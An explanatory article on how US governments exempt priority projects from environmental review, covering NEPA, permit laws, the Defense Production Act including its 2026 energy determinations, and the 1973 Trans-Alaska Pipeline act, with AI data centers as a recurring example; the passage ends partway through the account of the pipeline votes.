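# Legislative and emergency overrides of environmental review for priority projects

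## What environmental review requires and how governments set it aside

Environmental review is a government's study of a project's likely effects on land, water, air, wildlife and people before it approves, funds or builds the project. An override is a government act that exempts a project from that study or from environmental permits, declares those requirements satisfied, or limits courts' power to enforce them. Governments have used overrides for oil and gas pipelines, border barriers and chip factories. The rapid building of data centers for artificial intelligence, and of power plants to run them, has raised the question of whether governments will use overrides again. The effect of an override depends on which legal requirements were obstructing the project. In the United States, those requirements come from several statutes and from federal, state and local authorities.

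### What NEPA requires

The central US law on environmental review is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. It applies to federal agencies and affects a private company only indirectly, when the company needs an agency's permit, money or land. Even so, more than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025).

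The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires environmental review for a "major federal action", meaning one under substantial federal control and responsibility. A project does not count if it has little or no federal funding, or if the agency's part is too small to control the outcome. NEPA also does not apply where Congress has exempted the action, where compliance would conflict with another federal law, or where a statute dictates the agency's decision and leaves it no discretion.

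Once NEPA applies, a project's expected effects determine the level of review. The lightest level is the categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that an agency has found normally have no significant effect, such as drilling test bores to sample soil for a railway. The agency checks for unusual conditions at the site and, if it finds none, goes ahead with little paperwork. If no exclusion fits and the effects look minor or uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment, generally within a year and in no more than 75 pages. The assessment ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to go on to the third level of review.

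That third level, the environmental impact statement, is for actions with reasonably foreseeable significant effects. MacGregor (2025) listed the usual steps in a staff memo for Republicans on the House Committee on Natural Resources. The agency announces its intent, asks the public what the study should cover, publishes a draft for at least 45 days of comment, publishes a final version, waits 30 days and then issues its decision. The document must describe the project's effects, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, and any resources it would permanently use up. Since 2023 the statute has set a general limit of two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects.

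Very few actions receive a full impact statement. The Congressional Research Service puts categorical exclusions at 95% or more of the total, assessments at about 4% and impact statements at 1% or less. Of 192,707 reviews for projects under the 2009 economic stimulus law, 841 were impact statements. But pipelines, large power plants and other big industrial projects tend to be among the few that receive one.

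### How a procedural law stops construction

NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action," in the Supreme Court's words. It does not require an agency to refuse a harmful project or choose the least harmful option. It has still halted construction many times, because an agency's permit depends on the environmental study behind it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision challenge it in court, and directs judges to set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. If the study is defective, a court can set aside the permit. The company then has to stop construction until the agency finishes a better study, even if the agency goes on to issue the same permit again.

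For most of NEPA's history, a judge who found a violation could choose among several remedies. Vacatur, which courts treated as the ordinary remedy, cancels the approval. Remand without vacatur sends the study back for correction while the approval stands. Judges tended to choose this when the defect was small or when cancellation would do great damage, such as making a project lose its funding. An injunction orders work to stop. To get one before a full ruling, a plaintiff has to show that they are likely to succeed on the merits, that irreparable harm is likely, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

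Fewer than 1% of actions under NEPA have ended up in court. According to MacGregor's memo, challengers sue over impact statements more often than over lighter reviews, so the risk falls mostly on large projects. The 2026 permitting act, which President Trump signed on December 3, removed much of that risk. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), the act gives challengers 150 days to sue, leaves remand as the only remedy for a flawed review, and bars preliminary injunctions that rest on a NEPA violation alone. Governments adopted the overrides of earlier decades at a time when a NEPA suit could stop a project outright. An agency must still finish its review before approving a project, so NEPA can still cause delays at the start.

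### Seven County and the scope of review

The Supreme Court had already weakened NEPA suits in its May 29, 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case involved a planned railway in Utah, about 85 miles long, to carry waxy crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses rail lines, prepared an impact statement and approved the line. It did not study in detail the extra oil drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued.

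In August 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., vacated parts of both the study and the approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the court reasoned that because the Board could have refused the railway on environmental grounds, it had to consider the drilling and refining, even though it could not regulate either.

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, but they split five to three on the reasons. Justice Kavanaugh held for the majority that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on what an impact statement covers and in how much detail. An agency may confine its review to the project at hand and leave out other projects separate in time or place, even if they are foreseeable and would not happen without the first. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three, would have ruled more narrowly. She reasoned that a railway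 has to carry whatever lawful freight customers bring, so the Board could not have rejected the line because of its cargo, and studying the cargo's effects could not have changed the decision.

The majority also said that a gap in the study does not justify canceling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after filling the gap. This test is hard for challengers to meet, since an agency that has already approved a project seldom gives a court such a reason.

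Lawyers disagree about how new this is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has decided, according to the *Texas Law Review* article *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*. They were the respondents in each case, which ordinarily means they had won in the lower court. NEPA had its force in the lower courts, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County* is an instruction to those courts. The ruling gives an agency that favors a project much of what an override would, including a shorter study and a better chance of surviving a lawsuit. But the agency still has to do a study, and the ruling does not loosen the pollution limits in other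 statutes.

### Permits and local approvals

A company's permission to build comes from permits, not from completing a NEPA review. Unlike NEPA, several federal permit laws limit the harm a project may cause.

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution. The permit caps emissions and generally requires modern pollution controls. The applicant must also show that the plant will not raise local air pollution above national health standards. State agencies issue most of these permits. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to put soil or other fill into federally protected waters, which include some wetlands. The Corps must deny the permit if a practicable alternative would do less damage to the water.

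The Endangered Species Act requires a federal agency to consult government wildlife experts and make sure that its action is not likely to jeopardize a protected species. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that this duty covers only decisions in which the agency has discretion. The act also forbids anyone, including a private landowner, to kill or harm protected animals without a permit.

State and local rules also apply. Counties and cities use zoning to decide what an owner may build on a piece of land, and they usually issue the building permit too. States control most water rights and regulate electric utilities. Some states, including California, have their own environmental review laws.

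### A gas-powered data center, layer by layer

Suppose a company buys 500 acres of private farmland for a data center and plans to power it with its own gas turbines. The company takes gas from a pipeline that runs within the state, accepts no federal money, and keeps its buildings and roads away from streams and wetlands.

This project may need no NEPA review, because no federal agency has a decision to make. The turbines need an air permit, but the state issues it, and a state's decision is not a federal action. (Even where the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues the permit, a 1974 statute exempts Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA.) Without a federal permit, the Endangered Species Act doesn't require consultation either, though the company would still break the law by clearing trees where protected bats are roosting. The two approvals most likely to hold the project up are the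 state air permit and the county's decision to rezone farmland for industry. Neighbors can challenge both even if NEPA doesn't apply.

Small changes in the plan bring in the federal government. If the access road has to cross a protected wetland, the company needs the Corps's permission. For a minor crossing, it can often rely on a nationwide permit, a general approval that the Corps has already reviewed under NEPA. A larger crossing needs an individual permit with its own review and, if protected species are present, a consultation. The project would also need NEPA review if it used a federal loan, federal land, or a new interstate gas pipeline, which requires a federal certificate. A developer can therefore often avoid NEPA through its choice of site and financing, without asking any government for an override.

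### The devices of override

Governments have nine main ways to set these requirements aside, and often combine several in one statute.

| Device | What the government does | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Declares that NEPA or another named law does not apply | The review and lawsuits over it | Permits under other laws; state and local approvals |
| Declaring review sufficient | Accepts an existing study as full compliance | Further study and lawsuits over its quality | Permits; state and local approvals |
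| Ordering a permit to issue | Commands an agency to grant an approval, often by a set date | The agency's power to refuse and, usually, NEPA review of that permit | Permits the order does not name; state and local approvals |
| Ratification | Confirms permits by statute, whatever their defects | Lawsuits over those permits | The conditions written into the permits; approvals the statute does not name |
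| Jurisdiction stripping | Takes away courts' power to hear certain claims | Enforcement through lawsuits | The legal duties, which still bind the agency |
| Waiver power | Authorizes an official to set named laws aside for certain projects | Any law within the grant that the official chooses | Laws outside the grant; the Constitution |
| Emergency timetable | Shortens the time for study and comment | Months or years of review, and much public comment | The duty to review; the permits; lawsuits |
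| Limits on remedies | Stops courts from halting a project over a violation | Injunctions and vacatur | The review; the permits; a court's power to order corrections |
| Non-enforcement | Declines to penalize violations | The immediate risk of federal penalties | The law itself; lawsuits by private citizens |

A NEPA exemption would change nothing for the data center on private farmland. Only a measure that applied to the air permit or the zoning decision would help. Congress can displace state and local law, but it must do so expressly or by clear implication, and a NEPA exemption does not displace those laws in either way.

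Congress can exempt projects from NEPA by changing a definition. The Building Chips in America Act of 2023 did so by providing that certain subsidized chip factories were not major federal actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). A categorical exclusion is formally different because it is a way of complying with NEPA, but the difference is smaller when Congress writes the exclusion itself. Congress, unlike an agency, is not limited to excluding actions that normally have no significant effect, and at least one court has allowed an agency to apply an exclusion written by Congress without checking for unusual conditions at the site.

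Agencies sometimes try to reuse an old study without help from Congress, but this can fail. Interior Department officials approved the first data center on federal land, in Nevada, based on a review done for a solar power plant. In September 2026, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*, an appeals board within the department put the approval on hold because environmental groups were likely to show that relying on the solar review violated NEPA. A statute declaring that review sufficient would have defeated their claim.

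When a statute orders an agency to issue a permit, the agency no longer has discretion, so NEPA and the consultation duty of the Endangered Species Act generally do not apply, even if the statute mentions neither. A short deadline can also make NEPA inapplicable, because NEPA does not require a review that another law leaves too little time to complete.

Congress can end a lawsuit over a permit by ratifying the permit or by stripping courts of jurisdiction. Ratification changes the law that the court applies, so that a permit based on a faulty study becomes valid. Jurisdiction stripping leaves that law unchanged but bars courts from hearing the claim. Because judges read jurisdiction-stripping provisions narrowly and want persuasive evidence that Congress meant to bar the claim in question, a cautious drafter uses both methods.

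Congress can authorize waivers of environmental review in advance and let an official apply them project by project. In 2020, a federal court in Washington declined to require NEPA compliance for border wall construction because a statute let the Department of Homeland Security waive NEPA.

A willing agency can set emergency timetables without a new statute. After President Trump declared a national energy emergency in 2025, the Interior Department adopted procedures that it used to review a hardrock mining project in 14 days, a case that MacGregor cites with approval. A company has a harder time making a reluctant agency move quickly. The 2023 amendments let a project's sponsor sue over a missed deadline. Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a coal mine in Montana, sued in February 2024, but the judge found the claim premature, and the agency did not issue its study until June 2025.

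Limiting the remedies courts can order leaves agencies' legal duties in place but removes most of their reason to fear a lawsuit. Sankar (2026), writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that NEPA would be virtually impossible to enforce without meaningful judicial remedies, especially against officials acting in bad faith. This objection is stronger for NEPA than it would be for the Clean Air Act, because NEPA carries no fines and lawsuits have been the main way to enforce it.

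Non-enforcement gives a company the least protection. It matters mainly for permits, where a regulator can let a plant run its turbines without one and impose no fine. The plant is still breaking the law, however. The Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act all allow private citizens to sue violators, and a later administration can generally seek civil penalties for up to five years after the violation.

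## Wartime plant building and the Defense Production Act

Between 1940 and 1945 the US government paid for thousands of new war plants, and some sites went from farmland to production in under two years. No general law required environmental review, so none slowed construction. Companies lacked money, land and materials, and the government created separate legal powers to supply each. Congress later put some of those powers into the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which presidents still use for energy projects.

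### Who paid for the war plants

In 1940, a company that built a weapons factory risked owning a plant that nobody would need in peacetime. That October, Congress let companies deduct the cost of a defense plant over five years, but the tax break was not enough incentive for them to build the largest and riskiest plants.

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, set up the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940. The Defense Plant Corporation took on the financial risk by paying for each factory and keeping the title, while a private company oversaw construction and ran the plant under a lease. The rent was often a dollar a year if the output went to the government, and the company usually had an option to buy the plant after the war. The Defense Plant Corporation spent about $7 billion on some 2,300 projects. By 1945 it owned roughly nine-tenths of the country's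 capacity to make synthetic rubber and magnesium.

### Land and materials

A government can condemn private land, which means taking it through a court and paying the owner its value. Arguments over the price can last for years. The Second War Powers Act, which President Roosevelt signed on March 27, 1942, let federal officials take possession as soon as they filed a condemnation petition and settle the price later. The War Department had held a similar power since 1917, and the new act extended it to other agencies. Owners kept their constitutional right to fair payment but could not stay on the land while they argued over the amount.

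Materials were harder to get than land. Officials gave defense orders preference ratings, and suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. Soon so many orders carried top ratings that a rating no longer guaranteed delivery. The War Production Board, which ran the system from January 1942, stopped most nonessential construction that April. During 1943 it divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum directly among the agencies that needed them.

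These shortages kept some war plants from ever opening. In July 1942, mainly for lack of steel, the government canceled a huge shipyard that the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins was constructing in New Orleans. Higgins already had the land, a federal contract and workers on the site.

### Willow Run and Hanford

Henry Ford already owned most of the site for Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, so the project needed little of the government's power over land and displaced few people. The Defense Plant Corporation financed the building. Crews began clearing the ground in late March 1941, and the plant finished its first bomber from Ford-made parts in September 1942.

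Large-scale production took much longer. Ford completed only 56 bombers in 1942 and did not approach its goal of one an hour until 1944. The plant needed some 40,000 workers in an area with little housing, and many lived in trailers and shacks or soon quit. Frequent changes to the bomber's design also forced Ford to rework its tools. Building the plant quickly did little to solve either problem.

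The Army seized land at Hanford, Washington, because it wanted a remote site beside the Columbia River for making plutonium. A federal judge gave it possession under the Second War Powers Act on February 23, 1943. About 1,500 people lived on farms and in small towns there. Notices began to arrive in early March, and some families had only a few weeks to leave. The Wanapum, a Native people who fished and wintered along that stretch of the river, also lost access to it. The first reactor started up on September 26, 1944, 19 months after the judge's order, and the first plutonium reached the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in February 1945.

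Hanford's operators released radioactive iodine into the air, returned contaminated cooling water to the river and poured liquid waste into the ground. They stored the most dangerous waste in underground tanks, the first of which engineers had designed as temporary. Decades later, the site's 177 tanks still held about 56 million gallons, and roughly a million gallons had leaked. The Energy Department expects the cleanup to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and last most of this century. Wartime haste explains only part of the waste problem, since Hanford kept producing plutonium for the Cold War until the 1980s and most of the waste dates from after 1945. The government kept the postwar operations secret too, so nobody outside could question how it handled the waste.

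Neither case shows how much time a waiver of environmental review would save. NEPA and the main federal permit laws for air and water date from the 1970s, so the wartime government had no environmental review to waive. Today, a factory that the federal government pays for, owns and builds on condemned land would almost certainly be a major federal action under NEPA. A president who wanted to repeat the wartime program would therefore need an override in addition to the wartime powers.

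### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, and modeled much of it on the controls used in World War II. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, Congress renewed only three of the act's seven original titles in 1953. It let the other four lapse, which ended the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate credit.

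Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other work. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these priority orders, known as rated orders, each year. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Before controlling how a material reaches the general civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A separate clause that Congress added in 1975 lets the president direct scarce equipment and services to energy production, including the construction of energy facilities.

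Title III lets the government make or guarantee loans, buy goods, commit to future purchases, and subsidize production. It is the part of the act closest to the Defense Plant Corporation, although its support usually goes to privately owned plants. Before using section 303 for purchases, purchase commitments or subsidies, the president generally has to find that the product is essential to national defense and that industry will not supply it in time without help. Support above $50 million for a single shortfall also needs an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president can waive these conditions in a declared national emergency.

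Title III depends on appropriations. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in a single pandemic relief law. In *The Defense Production Act*, Colin Grabow (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that a wartime law has been turned to general use, with presidents of both parties subsidizing favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense.

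These powers could help the gas-powered data center on private farmland, described earlier, if the company had a site but faced a wait of several years for turbines. A Title I order could move it ahead of the manufacturer's other customers, who would wait longer. A Title III loan could help pay for the turbines. Neither would give the company its state air permit or make the county rezone the land, and the loan could even bring the project under NEPA.

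### Whether the act can waive environmental law

The DPA contains no authority to waive NEPA, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act or the Endangered Species Act. Presidents invoke it in the language of war and emergency, and people often mistake it for a power to suspend other laws. In *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy And Infrastructure Strategy*, a client briefing from the law firm Foley & Lardner, Johnson (2026) told companies that DPA support does not automatically displace other legal requirements.

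The rest of the act supports that reading, because Congress wrote exemptions into it where it wanted them. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they cooperate under an approved agreement, and section 709 exempts DPA regulations from the usual federal rulemaking procedures. The act has no equivalent clause for environmental law. Congress did add one to the Federal Power Act in 2015, to protect power plants that break environmental rules while obeying a federal emergency order to run.

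A few phrases in the DPA give some support to the view that it overrides environmental law. Section 303 lets the government make purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law," apart from a rule against spending money that Congress has not appropriated. The quoted phrase most naturally refers to procurement law, because the rest of the sentence deals with quantities, contract terms, advance payments and the length of commitments, though read alone it could cover almost anything. Under the procurement reading, the seller's factory must still comply with its pollution permit.

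Section 707 is a more serious possibility. It protects a person from "damages or penalties" for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with a DPA rule, regulation or order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It is mainly used in contract disputes. A manufacturer that delivers a civilian order late because it had to fill a military order first can use it as a defense when the customer sues. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders, the Supreme Court held that the section gives immunity but does not make the government repay a company's costs.

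A company could try to extend this to pollution. If the Energy Department ordered it to deliver power by a certain date, and it could comply only by running turbines without a permit, it might argue that section 707 barred any fine. The words "penalties" and "indirectly" help that argument. But the company would have to show that the violation resulted from obeying the order, and a court could ask why it had not rented cleaner equipment or applied for the permit sooner. Even if the company won, it would have no permit, and a judge could still order the turbines shut down because section 707 does not mention injunctions.

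A valid federal order overrides a state rule that makes obeying the order impossible, so the government could argue that a Title I order displaces a state permit requirement or a state's refusal to let a facility operate. The argument is weaker against federal environmental statutes, because the Constitution does not rank the DPA above other acts of Congress. It is also easier to make for an existing plant that a state has closed than for a new one, since Title I refers to contracts, materials, services and facilities but has no process for approving a building site.

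### The limit on presidential seizure

A president might try to go beyond the DPA by claiming emergency power under the Constitution, as President Truman did during the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take control of most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

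Justice Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947, when it wrote a major labor law. The DPA then included a power to requisition property, but the administration had not met the conditions for using it. Government lawyers called the procedure much too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

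Later courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson reasoned that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will. Truman's seizure fell into the last category. An order that simply declared a power plant exempt from NEPA would too, because Congress has specified when NEPA applies. The three dissenters, led by Chief Justice Vinson, argued that the president had a duty to keep the troops supplied with steel until Congress could act. The steelworkers struck for about seven weeks after the ruling.

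*Youngstown* does not stop Congress from granting the power that Truman lacked. A Cold War draft law still in force lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain defense orders, and Congress could also restore the DPA's requisition power. The case is a less reliable check on unlawful exemptions than on seizures. The steel companies had reason to sue because the government was taking their property. A company that receives an unlawful exemption would welcome it, so the challenge would have to come from neighbors, environmental groups or states that could show harm.

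### Uses in 2001, 2020 and 2022

In January 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, was close to bankruptcy, and gas suppliers were refusing to sell to it on credit. On January 19, the day before leaving office, President Clinton invoked the DPA together with a natural gas law. The Energy Department ordered suppliers to keep delivering, President Bush extended the order until February 6, and the gas kept flowing. The order compelled private sales of gas from existing wells through existing pipelines, so it required no new construction. When California wanted new power plants that year, Governor Gray Davis used the state's emergency law to shorten their environmental approval.

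COVID-19 outbreaks had closed several large slaughterhouses, in some cases under pressure from local health officials, when President Trump signed an executive order on meatpacking on April 28, 2020. The order found meat and poultry essential under the DPA and authorized Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue to use Title I. Perdue pressed companies and governors to keep plants open under federal health guidance but did not issue binding production orders, so the order was weaker than it looked. Slaughter recovered to near its normal level by June, although the order's effect is hard to separate from that of new safety measures and returning workers.

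Later, families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods, one of the largest meat companies. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had stayed open at the federal government's direction. Two federal appeals courts rejected the argument in 2021 and 2022, finding that the government had encouraged Tyson to operate but had not directed it to. The rulings settled which courts would hear the cases, not how far section 707 reaches, but they suggest that a company hoping for immunity should get a specific order first.

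President Biden used Title III in June 2022 to support five clean-energy products: solar components, electric transformers and other grid parts, heat pumps, insulation, and equipment for making and using hydrogen. Congress provided $500 million for the DPA that August in the Inflation Reduction Act. Although Biden had declared both heat pumps and transformers essential to national defense, the Energy Department put $250 million into a program for making heat pumps, while transformers got no comparable program.

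### The April 2026 energy determinations

On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five determinations under section 303 of the DPA, relying on the national energy emergency declared in January 2025. They cover coal and steady "baseload" power, grid equipment, natural gas, petroleum, and large-scale energy infrastructure. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026) reports that Trump waived paragraphs 1 to 6 of section 303(a). Those paragraphs set the DPA's own conditions for spending, including congressional approval for support above $50 million, and Trump did not waive any environmental law.

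The broadest of the five determinations, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on large-scale infrastructure, authorizes the energy secretary to make purchases, commitments and financial arrangements. The department can pay for the work of obtaining a permit, but the permit is still required. Trump listed "permitting" among the things essential to national defense, along with engineering, site preparation and "enabling infrastructure", and named "regulatory delays" as a reason that industry could not deliver in time. In the natural gas determination, the White House also cited "permitting delays" and offered only financial remedies.

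The determinations give data centers no special status. Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026) reported that the infrastructure determination covered data centers, but the determination does not mention them. Neither does the White House determination on grid equipment, which lists transformers, transmission lines and substations. The coal determination comes closest. In it, the White House argued that the country needs coal power partly for "the high-energy demands of emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". A power plant or substation that serves a data center could therefore qualify for support. The data center itself would qualify only if it counted as "energy-related infrastructure", which is a strained reading for a building that consumes electricity.

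ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment Energy Project Bottlenecks* noted that the administration had initially named no projects, funding or timelines, and contrasted this with Biden's heat pump program. Congress had already supplied a source of funding, however. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the July 2025 budget law set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases, available until September 30, 2027, and did not specify further how to spend it.

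The awards began within two months:

| Announced in 2026 | Project | Federal support |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| June 4 | West Gateway export terminal, Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| October 8 | Refineries and petroleum storage | Up to $150 million |
| Mid-October | Transmission for Appalachian Power, Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
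| October 19 | Constitution Pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

These total about $742 million, and none is for a data center. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity* (2026) and *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describe planned support and put "up to" before each amount. Construction was slower to follow. The Appalachian Power project alone will take two years and should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity. The administration also promised that the refinery money would lower fuel prices, but experts interviewed for CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) doubted this.

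The Constitution Pipeline is the clearest test of whether DPA money can overcome a permit problem. New York blocked the 125-mile gas line in 2016 by refusing a water-quality certificate required by the Clean Water Act. The developer later dropped the project, then revived it. Roll Call reported that Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, was still calling for the pipeline's approval at the October 2026 announcement. The $42 million could help with construction costs but could not replace a missing certificate.

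### Current authorization

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December, Congress extended it again to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

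The latest extension, part of a stopgap spending law, moved the DPA's expiry to December 11, 2026, according to the August 2 bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, reported that the Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and the president signed it on September 2. Without another extension, the government will lose its main powers under Titles I and III after December 11. Section 707 has no expiry date, so companies that obeyed earlier orders would keep their protection.

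The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a longer renewal, which would extend the act to September 30, 2031, though the bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. The bill would remove the requirement that Congress approve section 303 support above $50 million, and would let the DPA fund carry over $2 billion in uncommitted money each year, up from $750 million. But it would narrow Title I, allowing the president to issue priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. That condition would not prevent orders for power plants while the 2025 energy emergency remains in force.

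## The Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act of 1973

Congress can set aside environmental law for a project, a power the DPA does not give the president. In November 1973, less than four years after NEPA took effect, Congress ordered federal agencies to approve an oil pipeline across Alaska and barred almost all lawsuits against their approvals. The companies received their federal right-of-way about ten weeks later and began moving oil in June 1977. The Interior Department had already finished its environmental study, so Congress cut off a dispute over whether the study was good enough rather than skipping the review.

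### The discovery and the first injunction

Atlantic Richfield and its partner Humble Oil struck oil at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast, in 1968. The consulting firm DeGolyer & MacNaughton soon estimated that the field held 5 to 10 billion barrels (Kling, 1985). Because sea ice closes that coast to ordinary tankers for most of the year, the companies planned a 48-inch pipeline running 789 miles south to the ice-free port of Valdez. They ordered the pipe from Japan in 1969, before they had permission to lay it.

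The federal government owned the land along about 641 miles of the route, so the companies needed rights-of-way from the Interior Department. The Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 limited a pipeline's right-of-way to the ground under the pipe plus 25 feet on either side, or 54 feet for this line. According to the appeals court in *Wilderness Society v. Morton* (1973), the companies asked in June 1969 for that strip, another 46 feet beside it for construction, and 100 feet more for a road along the northern part of the route. In September, a federal task force pointed out that this request conflicted with the 1920 act. The companies applied again in December, this time for a 54-foot right-of-way and separate "special land use permits" for the extra space.

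The Wilderness Society, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Defense Fund sued in March 1970. On April 23, Judge George Hart temporarily barred the department from issuing the permits. He reasoned in *Wilderness Society v. Hickel* (1970) that the department did not appear to have complied with NEPA and that the applications amounted to a single request for a right-of-way wider than the law allowed. Commentators at the time tended to overlook the width issue, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), although it later stopped the project.

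### The impact statement

The department published a draft impact statement in January 1971. *Environmental Trade Offs and Other Choices* (*Resources*, 1974) reports that critics widely regarded the draft as inadequate and that Rogers Morton, the new interior secretary, ordered a thorough restudy. The final statement, published on March 20, 1972, ran to six volumes. The government put its cost of complying with NEPA at more than $9 million.

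The pipeline's risks required extensive study. Hot oil in a buried pipe could thaw the permafrost that supported it. A raised pipe could block migrating caribou. About 70% of the route lay within 25 miles of a recorded earthquake epicenter, and an earthquake in 1964 had wrecked Valdez.

The companies first planned to bury most of the line, but a little over half of the finished pipeline runs above ground, on supports that keep its heat away from the frozen soil. Government geologists had warned about thawing as early as 1970, and the companies ran their own tests, so NEPA was not solely responsible for the change, but the injunction gave the engineers time to make it.

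Along with NEPA, land claims delayed the pipeline in these years. Alaska Natives claimed much of the land along the route, and Congress did not settle their claims until December 1971.

Morton announced in May 1972 that the department would grant the permits. In August, Judge Hart lifted the injunction and dismissed the lawsuits.

### The 1973 ruling on width

On February 9, 1973, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed Hart's decision because of the width limit alone. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that Congress had intended in 1920 for all construction work to stay inside the strip. The crews could not do that because they needed about 55 feet on one side of the pipe so that heavy tractors could lower it into the ditch and pass one another. The "special land use permits" did not solve the problem, since the department's rules required such permits to be revocable and the court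 found that this one was not. The court barred the permit until Congress either changed the width limit or exempted the project from it. In April the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The environmental groups had also argued that the impact statement gave too little attention to a pipeline through Canada, or to waiting until the government knew more about that route. The appeals court declined to decide the NEPA claims because it wanted to rule quickly, the width limit stopped the project anyway, and the NEPA issues might change before a court had to decide them. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the statement was adequate.

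Congress could therefore have removed the obstacle without overriding NEPA, by allowing a wider right-of-way and letting the courts finish the case. Title I of the law it eventually passed allowed wider rights-of-way for oil and gas pipelines on federal land generally, and expressly kept NEPA in force for them. Congress decided separately, in a much closer vote, to end the NEPA suit over the Alaska line.

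### The votes in Congress

Few members opposed the pipeline itself. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, said in *Remarks by Rep. Gerald R. Ford on the floor of the House* (1973) that he knew of no member who wanted to leave the oil in the ground. Members disagreed about the route and how much further review the project should face.

Senators Walter Mondale and Birch Bayh proposed an eight-month study of the Alaskan and Canadian routes before Congress chose between them. The Senate rejected the proposal on July 13. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Alaskan Pipeline Right of Way I* (1973), letters that reached the Senate after the vote confirmed that the State Department had concealed Canada's willingness to negotiate. The League, an environmental group, opposed the Alaskan route, but *Resources* also reported that Congress faced demands that autumn to examine what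 the department knew.

Mike Gravel, a Democratic senator from Alaska, then offered an amendment to protect the pipeline from further court challenges. Supporters argued that the government had already studied the line at length. Backers of a similar bill said it aimed to avoid further "costly judicial review", according to a House document held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Henry Jackson, the senator who had sponsored both NEPA and the pipeline bill, opposed the amendment. He warned that it "would set a dangerous precedent", according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Alaskan Pipeline Right of Way II* (1973).

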